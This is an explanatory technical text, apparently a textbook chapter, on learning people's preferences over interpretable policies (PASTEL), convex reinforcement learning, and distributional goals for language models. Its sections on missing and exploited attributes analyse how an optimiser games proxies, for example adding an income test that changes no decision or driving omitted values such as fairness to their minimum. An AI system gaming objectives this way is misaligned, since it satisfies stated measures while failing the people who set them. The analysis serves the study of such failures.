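The difference is 0.25, so the predicted chance that the person prefers Q is 1/(1 + exp(−0.25)) = 0.56. The person does prefer Q. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become:

(0.5, −0.5) + 0.44 × (−0.1, −0.6) ≈ (0.46, −0.76)

The weight on size changes six times as much as the weight on performance because the trees differ six times as much in size. The weight on performance also falls a little because the person chose the tree that performs worse. The new weights give the same choice a 60% chance. If the old weights had given it a 95% chance, the answer would have changed them only about a ninth as much.

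### Choosing which trees to compare

The Pareto filter removes comparisons with obvious answers. If one tree performs better than another and is also smaller, anyone who values both attributes will choose it, however they weight them. If a thousand trees have two unrelated attributes, seven or eight of them are on the Pareto frontier on average. Eight trees form 28 pairs, while the full thousand form 499,500. The filter removes fewer trees as attributes are added. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, note that with many objectives nearly every candidate is on the frontier.

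The filter also requires knowing in advance which direction of each attribute is better. This is clear for performance, but less so for whether the tree tests a particular input. One regulator may want a loan tree to test income, while another thinks income tests shut out poor applicants. Suppose performance is the only other attribute and the filter is set to favor trees that test income. A tree without an income test then stays on the frontier only if it performs better than the trees with one. A regulator who dislikes income tests will always choose that tree, and so will one who doesn't care about them, so we can't tell dislike from indifference by their answers.

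To choose a pair from the frontier, PASTEL computes the weights that would follow from each possible answer and compares their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and lower for different ones. It chooses the pair with the lowest similarity, averaged over its estimates. For P and Q, the two possible sets of weights are (0.46, −0.76) and (0.56, −0.16), with a similarity of 0.73. Tree R, at (0.85, 0.7), is much closer to P. The two possible sets of weights for P and R have a similarity of 0.99, so PASTEL would choose P and Q instead.

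The rule mostly favours pairs of trees whose attribute vectors are far apart, because the two possible results differ by exactly the learning rate times the difference between those vectors, whatever the predicted probability. The formula therefore doesn't quite support Milani and colleagues' interpretation of low similarity as uncertainty about the answer. In the example, the person has a 51% chance of preferring R to P, which makes that answer harder to predict than the answer for P and Q, yet PASTEL ranks P and R lower.

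A common alternative is information gain, which measures how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the weights. Suppose two weight vectors are equally plausible. If one predicts a 90% chance that the person prefers Q and the other predicts 10%, the answer provides 0.53 bits of information about which vector is right. If both predict 50%, the answer is as uncertain as it can be but provides no information.

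Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use information gain to teach a robot arm how to carry objects near people. The robot has already seen demonstrations, but people tend to neglect some attributes when demonstrating a task, such as the distance to a bystander. An earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), dealt with this by asking for more demonstrations, whereas Merker and colleagues ask for comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the attributes the person taught well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. It then focuses its questions on the neglected attributes and tells the person which ones to consider.

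In simulation, this corrected starting point did up to 30.8% better than ordinary active learning, with the largest gains when there were few questions. In a user study, the corrected starting point and the explanations each helped, and using both helped more. A lender could similarly tell a regulator that two trees differ mainly in size, but a regulator who then looks only at size may overlook another difference that matters.

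### How PASTEL makes new trees

Each search runs for a fixed number of generations. To select a parent, PASTEL draws a few trees at random and takes the one with the highest utility. It selects two parents this way, sometimes swaps parts between them, then alters both.

A swap exchanges a randomly chosen subtree of one parent for a subtree of the other. For example, if one loan tree tests income for applicants with medium credit scores and another tests unpaid debt, a swap could replace the income test with the debt test. PASTEL then alters a random part of each tree in one of three ways:

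- It replaces a test or an action with a random one.
- It rebuilds a subtree so that it imitates the neural policy in the states that reach that point.
- It replaces a subtree with a single action, which makes the tree smaller.

*Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) describes bloat, a well-known problem in evolutionary search in which candidates grow larger without performing better. In PASTEL, the learned weight on size counteracts bloat, but only if the estimate of that weight is roughly right.

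Measuring performance is the slow part because PASTEL has to run each new tree in the environment. It saves time by giving more test runs to trees that could still be among the best. One search took about a minute, and a complete run with 20 questions took about five minutes, which is fast enough for a person to wait while it runs.

### The experiments

Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL in two simulated environments. CartPole is the pole-balancing task from earlier sections. In PotholeWorld, a car chooses among three lanes at each step and must avoid potholes. The attribute vector had four entries in each:

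| Attribute | CartPole | PotholeWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 to 500 | −170 to 49.95 |
| Depth | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Number of leaves | 1 to 1,024 | 1 to 1,024 |
| Yes-or-no attribute | Tree tests a particular input | Tree takes a particular action |

The people were simulated, each with a weight vector that divided a total of 1 among the four attributes in steps of 0.25, which gives 35 possible vectors. Milani and colleagues tested each vector three times with different random seeds, allowing 20 questions in CartPole and 40 in PotholeWorld. They compared PASTEL with two baselines. VIPER returns the tree with the highest reward, regardless of preferences. Randomized Dueling Preference Selection (RDPS) repeatedly compares the current preferred policy with a random alternative and keeps the winner, without estimating weights.

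PASTEL found better-aligned trees than both baselines in both environments. In PotholeWorld, RDPS chose well at first but barely improved with more questions. The advantage over VIPER is less impressive than it sounds, because VIPER maximises reward, and 15 of the 35 weight vectors used to simulate people give reward no weight. A more demanding baseline would also learn weights and build trees, but by a different method.

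Milani and colleagues removed parts of PASTEL one at a time to see which ones matter. The table gives the average alignment score, where 1 is best.

| Version | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Full PASTEL | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| No new trees | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| All questions first, then one search | 0.716 | 0.986 |
| No Pareto filter | 0.967 | 0.964 |
| Random pairs from the frontier | 0.971 | 0.988 |

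Choosing pairs carefully made almost no difference. Random pairs did slightly worse in PotholeWorld and slightly better in CartPole, and both differences were about the size of the statistical error. With only four attributes and at least 20 questions, most pairs on the frontier are probably informative enough.

Alternating between questions and search made a large difference in PotholeWorld but none in CartPole. Milani and colleagues explain that the initial CartPole trees were already varied enough for comparisons between them to reveal the weights. The initial PotholeWorld trees covered the good policies poorly, so asking all the questions before the search meant they were used to compare poor trees.

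This explanation is incomplete, because asking all the questions first also scored far worse than building no new trees (0.716 compared with 0.935). Both versions learned from comparisons of the same initial trees. The learned weights were therefore good enough to choose a tree from the initial set, but not to guide the search beyond it.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person's true weights on performance and size are (0.5, −0.5), but the initial trees are all about the same size. The answers then reveal little about the weight on size, and the estimate might be (0.5, −0.05). This estimate ranks the initial trees almost perfectly. The search then finds two new trees:

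| New tree | Performance | Size | Estimated utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Small | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.395 | 0.35 |

The algorithm returns the large tree if the questions are over, but if it can still ask about these two trees, one answer moves the weight on size a long way in the right direction. In PotholeWorld, the scores for the version that asked its questions first also varied far more than those of the other versions, which suggests that the search went badly wrong for some simulated people and worked well for others. This is the paper's best evidence for alternating between asking questions and building policies.

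### How far to trust the scores

The alignment score is relative to PASTEL's own search. Milani and colleagues set the top of the scale by running the evolutionary search with the true weights, and the bottom by running it with the opposite weights. A score of 0.98 therefore means that PASTEL did almost as well as the same search would have done with the person's true weights, but the tree could still be far from the best possible one. For example, if the search reached a utility of 0.6 with the true weights and 0 with the opposite weights, a score of 0.98 would correspond to a utility of about 0.59, even if the best possible tree had a utility of 0.9.

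The description of the noise tests is inconsistent. The paper's formula for a simulated answer multiplies the difference in utility by a parameter β. Milani and colleagues call β = 10 the easy setting and β = 50 the hard one, but in their formula a larger β makes answers more reliable:

| β | Label in the paper | Chance of choosing the better tree when utilities differ by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Easy | 73% |
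| 30 | Medium | 95% |
| 50 | Hard | 99% |

If the formula is right, PASTEL's main results come from the noisiest of the three settings, which counts in its favor. But the tests then don't show how well it works with even less reliable people.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated people answered according to a weighted sum of the four attributes, which is the same model that PASTEL fits. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can recover weights when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real people. Even then, the recovery was only partial, because the estimates soon stopped getting closer to the true weights. Milani and colleagues explain that further answers add little once the weights are good enough to rank the available trees. This doesn't harm the choice of tree, but the final weights aren't a precise record of what someone values.

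Milani and colleagues use fairness to motivate the paper, but they didn't test it as an attribute. It would be harder to handle than size, because the approval gap has to be estimated from test runs. Suppose a loan tree approves 55% of group A and 45% of group B, a true gap of ten percentage points. If the search tests the tree on 100 applicants from each group, the measured gap will be three points or less about 15% of the time. A search that compares hundreds of trees will tend to select ones whose measured gaps happened to be smaller than their true gaps, so the lender should measure the final tree's gap again on new applicants.

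### Evidence from real people

*Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system in which real people steered an evolutionary search for formulas that predict house prices and credit approval. While the search ran, 61 engineering students repeatedly saw two formulas and picked the one they found easier to interpret. A neural network learned each student's preferences from these answers, and the search looked for formulas that were both accurate and easy for that student to interpret. This was supervised learning, so it doesn't contradict Milani and colleagues' claim that PASTEL is the first such method for reinforcement learning policies.

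The students broadly agreed. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 is the difference random rankings would give, the learned rankings of two students differed by 0.13 on average, although some pairs disagreed much more. The difference between the students' rankings and a ranking by size was 0.25, so size was a reasonable but imperfect guide to what they found easy to interpret.

At the end, the students compared formulas from their own search with equally accurate formulas from a search that minimised size. They preferred their own by about 20 percentage points for the more complex house-price formulas, but preferred the size-based ones by about 7 points for credit approval. The credit formulas were simple sums and differences, so size reflected most of what mattered to the students. Learning a personal measure of simplicity may not be worth the effort for simple loan policies.

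The credit data included the applicant's sex, but the students couldn't have objected to a formula that used it, because Virgolin and colleagues didn't tell them what the variables meant.

### When an attribute is missing

Leaving out an attribute that someone cares about distorts the weights on the rest, as the earlier postcode example showed, and in PASTEL ten answers can be enough to reverse a weight. Suppose the regulator objects to postcode tests, but the attribute vector contains only performance and size. In every comparison, the tree with the postcode test scores 0.1 higher on performance and 0.2 lower on size, and the regulator rejects it. If the weights start at (0.5, −0.5) and the learning rate is 1, they are about (0.45, −0.39) after one answer and about (−0.01, 0.52) after ten. PASTEL then estimates that the regulator likes large trees and is indifferent to performance. Its search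 will produce the largest trees it can, and those trees can still test postcodes.

PASTEL's choice of questions makes this error hard to detect. The most revealing comparison would be between two trees with the same attribute vector, one with a postcode test and one without. The model predicts a 50% chance of the regulator choosing either tree, so a regulator who keeps choosing the same one must care about something that isn't on the list. But no answer to this question changes the weights, so PASTEL ranks the pair last, and a rule based on information gain would do the same. Deliberately asking a few such questions would be an easy way to test for missing attributes. Merker and colleagues' method doesn't solve the problem either, because it finds attributes that the person's teaching neglected only if they are already on the list.

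A missing attribute can also get worse while the search improves the others. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an agent that divides limited resources among several attributes that a person values, but whose objective covers only some of them. They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This happens because, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can lower it and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

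One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The person values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a total of 16, and the objective covers only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources evenly towards these two, the total first rises to 20, at (5, 5, 5, 5), so someone who checked early would conclude that the system was working well. The total then falls to about 14, at (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), if the lowest possible value is 0.

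Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss is unlimited if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. A lender's loss of fairness is limited because an approval gap can't exceed 100 percentage points. But the search may still lose a lot of fairness to gain very little reward, as in the lending simulation by Wen and colleagues.

The proposed remedy is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. PASTEL partly does this by revising the weights after every answer, but its list of attributes never changes. A regulator who notices the postcode tests would need a way to add "tests postcode" to the list.

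### When the search exploits an attribute

A listed attribute can also mislead the search if it is only a proxy for what the person wants. The number of leaves, for example, is a proxy for how easy a tree is to check. Suppose one of the lender's inputs is a risk index that an outside company computes from forty other inputs with a neural network. The tree "approve if the index is above 0.5" has only two leaves, and it may perform as well as a tree with twenty. PASTEL picks inputs at random for some of its changes, so it will probably try the index sooner or later. If size has a large negative weight, PASTEL will favor the two-leaf tree, even though the inspector can't check the index.

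The yes-or-no attribute in the CartPole experiments is even easier to exploit. It is 1 if the tree tests a particular input anywhere, even if the test affects no decision. The search can therefore satisfy it by adding a redundant test, like the income test in the three-leaf loan tree. If each attribute runs from 0 to 1 and all four have a weight of a quarter, the test adds 0.25 to the utility, and the extra leaf subtracts about 0.0002. A simulated person counts this as an improvement, but a regulator who asked for a tree that considers income would not be satisfied by an income test that changes nothing.

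Merging neighbouring leaves that have the same action, as Ringer and Tokic do when they prune trees, would remove this trick, but the search could still add a test that affects one applicant in a million. A person may notice such tricks by reading the recommended tree, but not from its attribute vector alone.

### Replies and later work

Milani and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They list fixed, linear preferences and simulated data as limitations, and say that how easy a policy is to interpret depends on who is reading it. They defend simulation on the grounds that it lets researchers check the learned weights against the true ones, which is impossible with real people. They also did not want to burden users with a study while they were still testing whether the method could work at all. It is reasonable to begin with simulated people for these reasons, but a lender would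 need evidence from real ones before relying on the method.

They also warn that a system may represent someone's preferences badly, or give them a false impression of being understood. Their safeguard is to show the user the learned weight for each attribute and the attributes of the final tree. This would help in the postcode example, where a regulator who saw weights of (−0.01, 0.52) would know at once that something had gone wrong, but not what. It wouldn't help with the risk index, because the regulator did express a strong preference for few leaves.

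There appears to be no direct follow-up by Milani and colleagues as of late 2026, but other researchers have improved on parts of the design. Quadt and colleagues list evolutionary methods that learn from people during the search. The earliest of these dates from 2003 and, like PASTEL, fits a weighted sum to pairwise comparisons. They criticise models that assume a constant trade-off between objectives. With a single weight on leaves, for example, cutting 1,000 leaves to 990 counts as much as cutting 15 to 5, although only the second change makes much difference to a reader.

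Quadt and colleagues' own method represents the person's preferences as a decision tree that divides the possible attribute vectors into regions and ranks the regions. It scores each candidate split by how well the threshold separates chosen options from rejected ones, and uses the split with the highest score. Suppose a regulator has made ten comparisons and the threshold is eight leaves. In seven comparisons the chosen tree has fewer than eight leaves and the rejected tree does not, in one the reverse is true, and in two both trees are on the same side of the threshold. The score is (7 − 1)/10 = 0.6. The resulting preference tree can represent a preference such as "fewer than eight leaves, and beyond that it doesn't matter". On synthetic benchmarks, the method was better than two earlier ones at finding the most preferred option, though the average quality of its final candidates was slightly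 worse. Quadt and colleagues also applied it to the design of safer cars, but not to policies.

Newer search systems have a language model write each new candidate, whereas PASTEL changes trees mostly at random. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), language model agents also run experiments on a program before they submit it for scoring. On two tasks that involved designing problem-solving rules, the system reached the same quality as earlier methods with far fewer evaluations. It scores programs automatically and doesn't learn from human preferences. A search this capable could find good loan policies sooner, but it would also more quickly find the risk index and the income test that changes nothing.

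## Training a policy when the preference is not a sum of rewards

PASTEL's evolutionary search can handle structural attributes, but behavioural attributes allow a more direct approach. They depend on the occupancy measure, and one can often calculate which small changes to it would raise the utility. Maximising a utility of the occupancy measure is called reinforcement learning with general utilities, or convex reinforcement learning.

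In the lender example from the section on fairness, policy X gives groups A and B expected returns of (10, 2), and policy Y gives them (2, 10). Suppose the utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two groups' expected returns, which ranks policies in the same order as Nash welfare. X and Y each have a utility of ln 10 + ln 2 = 3.00, and an even mixture of them, with expected returns of (6, 6), has a utility of ln 6 + ln 6 = 3.58.

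### Why value recursion fails

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. An algorithm can therefore choose an action based only on what may happen afterwards.

With a non-linear utility, the best choice in one condition can depend on what the policy does in another, even when no run contains both. Suppose each run takes place in either a boom or a recession, with equal probability, and the lender can follow X or Y in each. X and Y are equally good if we consider only a boom. But following X in both conditions gives (10, 2), while following X in a boom and Y in a recession gives (6, 6). Adding history to the state doesn't help, because the record of a boom contains nothing about recessions.

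In *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) point out that even the value function, the core quantity in most algorithms, isn't well defined for utilities that are not a sum of rewards.

### The gradient as a temporary reward

A smooth utility is almost linear for small changes, so its gradient at a policy can supply the weights for an ordinary step-wise reward. The slope of ln A is 1/A, so near policy X an extra unit of return adds about 0.1 to the utility if it goes to A and 0.5 if it goes to B. With these slopes as weights, X scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and Y scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.2, so ordinary training finds Y.

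Switching to Y would only reverse the problem, because the weights at Y favour X. The algorithm mixes the two policies instead, then recalculates the weights:

| Current behaviour | Expected returns | Temporary weights | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X only | (10, 2) | 0.1 and 0.5 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Three quarters X, one quarter Y | (8, 4) | 0.125 and 0.25 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Even mixture | (6, 6) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2 | 2 |

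At the even mixture X and Y tie, so the process stops.

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, developed this method for agents that have no reward and should visit all states as evenly as possible. It applies the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a general optimisation method from 1956:

1. Estimate the occupancy measure of the current mixture.
2. Calculate the gradient of the utility there, and use it as a step-wise reward.
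3. Find a nearly optimal policy for this reward with an ordinary algorithm.
4. Add that policy to the mixture with a small weight η, multiply the other weights by 1 − η, and repeat.

The method is reliable if the utility is concave, which means that a mixture's utility is never below the average utility of its parts. A concave function also never rises above its tangent, so the possible improvement is at most the best score under the temporary reward minus the current score. At X this limit is 5.2 − 2 = 3.2, although the mixture gains only 0.59. At the even mixture the limit is zero, so no combination of X and Y is better.

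A fixed η stops the mixture from settling exactly. With η = 0.1, the example passes (6, 6) in the seventh round and then moves back and forth between about (5.8, 6.2) and (6.2, 5.8), which lowers utility by less than 0.002. For smooth utilities, Hazan and colleagues prove that halving the acceptable error roughly doubles the number of rounds, however many states there are. Logarithms aren't smooth near zero, and the weight on B would be infinite if B received nothing. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm avoids this, but the number of rounds in their guarantee for even exploration then grows with the number of states.

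To follow a mixture, the agent draws one policy at the start of each run and keeps it. A single policy that randomises each decision can have the same occupancy measure, but averaging the policies' action probabilities doesn't produce it. Suppose a borrower who gets one loan always applies for a second, and the mixture is half "approve everyone" and half "deny everyone". Second applications occur only under "approve everyone", so the equivalent single policy approves half of first applications and all second ones. A policy with the averaged probabilities would approve half of each, so only a quarter of applicants would get a second loan instead of half.

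If the environment is small and fully known, the lender doesn't need the loop. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the achievable occupancy measures as a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides defined by linear constraints. The lender can use a standard solver to find the occupancy measure in this shape that maximises a concave utility, then compute the policy from it.

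### Rewards as moves in a game

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, present the same problem as a game. For the lender, the game follows from an identity: ln A is the lowest value of wA − ln w − 1 over all positive weights w. The utility is therefore

ln A + ln B = minimum over w₁ and w₂ of (w₁A + w₂B − ln w₁ − ln w₂ − 2)

One algorithm, the policy player, chooses a policy to make the expression in brackets large, and another, the cost player, chooses weights to make it small. With the weights fixed, the policy affects only the term w₁A + w₂B, so the policy player has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Against policy X, the cost player's best weights are 0.1 and 0.5, which equal the gradient.

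One way to play this game is the Frank–Wolfe method, in which the cost player responds to the average of all the policies so far and the policy player finds the best policy for the current weights. Either player can use a different algorithm. For example, the policy player can make one training update per round instead of solving each problem fully, and the cost player can adjust its weights gradually. Zahavy and colleagues show that many existing methods for imitation, exploration and constrained training are versions of this game. They also prove that the average policy converges to the optimum if both players learn well enough. With common algorithms, halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

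Zahavy and colleagues show that any algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning can be a component in solving these problems. They also prove that for some concave utilities no fixed step-wise reward has the same optimal policies, so the paper does not support the reward hypothesis, even though its title may sound as if it does. In the lender's game, the weights settle at 1/6 each, and under those weights X, Y and every mixture of them score 2. Someone who trained a new policy on only the final reward could therefore end up with X. The rewards change during training, and the lender still has to state its goal as a utility.

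### Improving a single policy

Storing a growing mixture of neural networks is awkward. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the parameters θ of one policy in small steps. The chain rule gives the direction:

gradient of utility in θ = gradient of expected return in θ, using the temporary reward

The algorithm runs the policy, calculates the temporary reward, makes one ordinary update and then recalculates the reward. Suppose a parameter p controls the lender's behaviour so that the two groups' returns are A = 2 + 8p and B = 10 − 8p. The slope of the utility with respect to p is 8/A − 8/B, which is about −2 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 0.5. Starting from p = 0.9, the updates therefore lower p until the returns are equal.

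Zhang and colleagues avoided estimating the occupancy measure because estimates of distributions over many states converge slowly. Their method solves a small game at every update to find the gradient. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) gives a more direct algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues prove that improving a policy in small steps leads to the best policy if the utility is concave in the occupancy measure and the policy can set its action probabilities separately in every state. This holds even though such a utility usually isn't concave in the action probabilities, which can cause small steps to get stuck. A neural network generally can't set these probabilities separately, because changing its parameters to adjust them in one state also affects other states.

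### Constraints and multipliers

A lender may prefer a firm target to a trade-off. Suppose it wants the highest return for A as long as B gets at least 4. The best mixture is three quarters X and one quarter Y, which gives A a return of 8 and B a return of 4.

The usual method adds a multiplier μ, which acts as a price for missing the target:

A + μ(B − 4)

For any fixed μ, this is an ordinary reward plus a constant. X is best when μ is below 1, but it misses the target. Y is best when μ is above 1, but it gives B far more than necessary. At μ = 1, all mixtures tie, so no fixed multiplier reliably leads to the right policy.

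Training has to adjust μ as it runs, raising it when B gets less than the target of 4 and lowering it when B gets more. X falls short of the target by 2 and Y exceeds it by 6, so the changes to μ cancel out when training chooses X three times as often as Y. The average over those rounds is (8, 4). The lender should use this average rather than the policy from the last round, which will be either X or Y.

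Zahavy and colleagues extend the method from linear constraints to convex ones. If the lender's decisions don't affect who applies, the method can easily handle a cap on the approval gap, because the cap amounts to two linear constraints, one for each direction of the gap. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) handles several targets at once by minimising the distance between a policy's returns and the acceptable region. A changing list of weights again sets the reward.

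Another option is a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit. This turns the constraint into part of a concave utility, but the result depends on how severe the penalty is.

### Utilities that are not concave

The stopping rule can fail badly when the utility is not concave. Suppose the utility is A² + B², which rewards inequality. At (6, 6) both temporary weights are 12, so X and Y tie at 144 and the algorithm stops. The utility there is 72, the lowest of any mixture of X and Y, while X alone has a utility of 104.

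Fairness measures can have this problem too. A penalty on the approval gap is concave if the lender's decisions don't affect who applies. If they do, each approval rate is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the policy, and the penalty may not be concave. A target such as "at least an even chance of a loan" causes a different problem. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so it gives the algorithm no direction for improving the policy.

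Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* that many practical utilities aren't concave. For these, they guarantee only that training approaches a point where small changes bring no improvement, which may not be the best policy. The game still provides an upper limit on the best possible utility, so a lender can see how much the policy might still improve.

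### Estimating behaviour in large problems

The temporary reward depends on the current occupancy measure, which the algorithm usually has to estimate. For ln A + ln B this is fairly easy, because the weights depend on only two averages. Estimation is much harder when the utility depends on every entry of the occupancy measure. If applicants have twenty yes-or-no characteristics, there are over a million possible states, and most will not appear in a sample of runs.

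*Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) approximates the occupancy measure as a weighted sum of chosen features. Barakat and colleagues fit a probability model, such as a neural network, to the states the policy visits. The error in their estimate depends on the number of the model's parameters rather than the number of states. They tested the method on learning from demonstrations, including tasks with continuous states and actions.

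*Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) runs the Frank–Wolfe loop with N agents at once and proves that convergence can be N times faster.

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) gives the strongest recent guarantees. It assumes that a short list of known features describes how the environment changes. The algorithm estimates these changes, calculates the temporary reward, and adds a bonus for rarely seen states so that the policy explores them. One version collects new runs for every update, and the number of runs it needs is proportional to 1/ε⁴, where ε is the acceptable error. Another reuses old runs and needs a number proportional to 1/ε², apart from an extra error that depends on the type of policy. Halving ε takes about sixteen times as many runs in the first version and four times as many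 in the second. The second rate matches the best results for ordinary rewards in the same setting.

These guarantees don't cover the lender's utility. Lin and colleagues assume the total utility is a sum of separate utilities for each time step, whereas ln A depends on A's return over the whole run. They also assume each entry of the gradient depends on at most a limited number of entries of the occupancy measure, but the weight on A depends on every transition that benefits A.

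### When only one run matters

All these methods maximise the utility of average behaviour. For the lender that tosses one coin to choose between X and Y, the utility of average behaviour is 3.58, but every run has a utility of only 3.00. Someone who judges each run separately gains nothing from the mixture.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually optimise average behaviour when they should care about behaviour over a small number of runs. The distinction makes no difference for ordinary rewards or for linear constraints that need to hold only on average, but it matters for most other utilities. They prove that the loss from ignoring it is at most proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs used to measure behaviour.

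In one experiment by Mutti and colleagues, an agent had six steps to visit three states as evenly as possible. The best policy for a single run based its actions on the states already visited and succeeded every time. The best policy for average behaviour chose actions at random and sometimes visited the states unevenly. The researchers used the simplest environments they could, to emphasise how general the problem is. In long runs, a policy that depends on the full history quickly becomes too large to compute.

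*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) proves that finding the best policy for one run is NP-hard even when the utility is smooth and concave. One hard case resembles the problem of a lender that must choose loans that add up exactly to its budget.

One practical method adds a running record of the agent's behaviour to the state, then searches through 4,000 simulated futures before each action. It beat the best policy for average behaviour in eight of nine tests and matched it in the other. For example, when the agent had to imitate an expert on a small grid called FrozenLake, the method reduced the squared difference between their behaviour from 0.05 to 0.02. The method needs a simulator, and the record becomes too large when there are many states and actions. But a lender with the utility ln A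 + ln B would need to record only two running totals.

### Preferences over the spread of returns

Some preferences concern how much the total varies between runs. A cautious lender might maximise its average profit in the worst tenth of runs, a measure called conditional value at risk. In the earlier gamble between 11 and nothing, the worst half of runs averages zero, so a lender that maximises its average profit in that half would take the certain profit of 5.

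*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) restores a form of value recursion for many such preferences. Its method adds the rewards received so far, called the stock, to the state and estimates the whole distribution of future returns instead of only the average. It then chooses the action with the best distribution of stock plus future return, so a lender close to a loss can act more cautiously than one with a large profit.

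The preference has to meet certain conditions:

- If one policy is at least as good as another from every starting state, it is also at least as good when the starting state is random.
- Multiplying all returns by the discount factor doesn't reverse the preference.
- In endless discounted runs, a small change in the returns can't cause a disproportionately large change in the score.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the method can fail if either of the first two conditions is not met. They leave open whether the third is necessary. The method can also handle several returns at once, so a lender could use it to maximise the average, over runs, of the worse-off group's return in each run. This objective meets all three conditions. An approval gap measured across runs fails the first condition, because approving only group A in a boom and only group B in a recession closes the overall gap,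 even though approvals are completely unequal in each half.

The researchers trained neural networks on small grids. In one experiment, a single agent had to reach whatever total reward they requested. It averaged 4.98 when they asked for 5, and −7.87 when they asked for −8. In another, the agent chose a safe goal when it had to maximise the outcomes of only its worst runs, and took more risks as more of its runs counted. It sometimes earned nothing, because errors in its estimates made all actions look equally good, so it moved at random. The researchers also trained one agent to reach various requested scores in the video game Pong.

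### Learning the utility from people

The methods so far require someone to write the utility down. If an expert can demonstrate good behaviour, the simplest alternative is to match the expert's occupancy measure. The temporary reward is positive for transitions the expert makes more often than the agent, and negative for those the expert makes less often. Zahavy and colleagues note that a well-known imitation method from 2004 is essentially this loop. But copying the behaviour doesn't reveal the reasons for it, so a lender entering a new market may copy approval patterns that no longer make sense there.

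*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) studies how to infer the utility itself from behaviour. One demonstration usually leaves many possibilities. If the available policies are X, Y and their mixtures, a lender that chooses (6, 6) could be maximising ln A + ln B, √A + √B or the lower of the two returns. Two comparisons between pairs of returns are enough to tell these three apart:

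| Utility | Choice between (10, 2) and (4, 4) | Choice between (12, 1) and (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| ln A + ln B | (10, 2) | (4, 4) |
| √A + √B | (10, 2) | (12, 1) |
| Lower of the two returns | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

Few methods for learning from human feedback use such answers. Subramani and colleagues point out that many assume a step-wise reward, and call for research that adapts them to other kinds of objective.

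A lender could combine existing methods by using ln A and ln B as attributes and learning a weight for each from a regulator's comparisons. If the weights are positive, the utility is concave and the gradient method applies, with each temporary weight multiplied by the learned one. The regulator's comparisons may only narrow the weights to a range. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with utilities with a parameter, which could represent this uncertainty. The lender could then look for a policy that does reasonably well for every weight in the range, instead of training on a single estimate.

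## Whole-policy attributes of language models

A language model is also a policy. In the usual setup for training on human feedback, as Lambert describes it, the state is a prompt and the action is a complete answer. A whole run consists of one prompt and one answer, because the answer doesn't determine the next prompt. The reward model scores that answer. For a given prompt, the occupancy measure is therefore the probability of each possible answer.

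Some of what people want from a language model concerns these probabilities. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, give the example of asking for a random number. Nobody has a reason to prefer 3 to 5, but a model that nearly always answers 7 has failed. Diversity in writing is similar. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, cite findings that using a language model can make each writer's text seem more creative while making different writers' texts more alike. Consistency is also wanted. A model that advises a lender should give the same recommendation when only the applicant's group changes, and checking this takes answers to several prompts.

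### A bonus that happens to give the right balance

Suppose a model writes 10% of its biographies about women, and its developer wants 50%. The developer adds a bonus r to the reward for each biography of a woman. If p is the share of biographies about women, the average bonus is p × r, which is highest when p is 1. Without any restraint, training therefore drives the share to 100%, however small the bonus is.

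Developers usually restrain training with a penalty for divergence from the original model, the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that served earlier as a measure of information cost. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse the policy that is best under this objective. It has a simple form:

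new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

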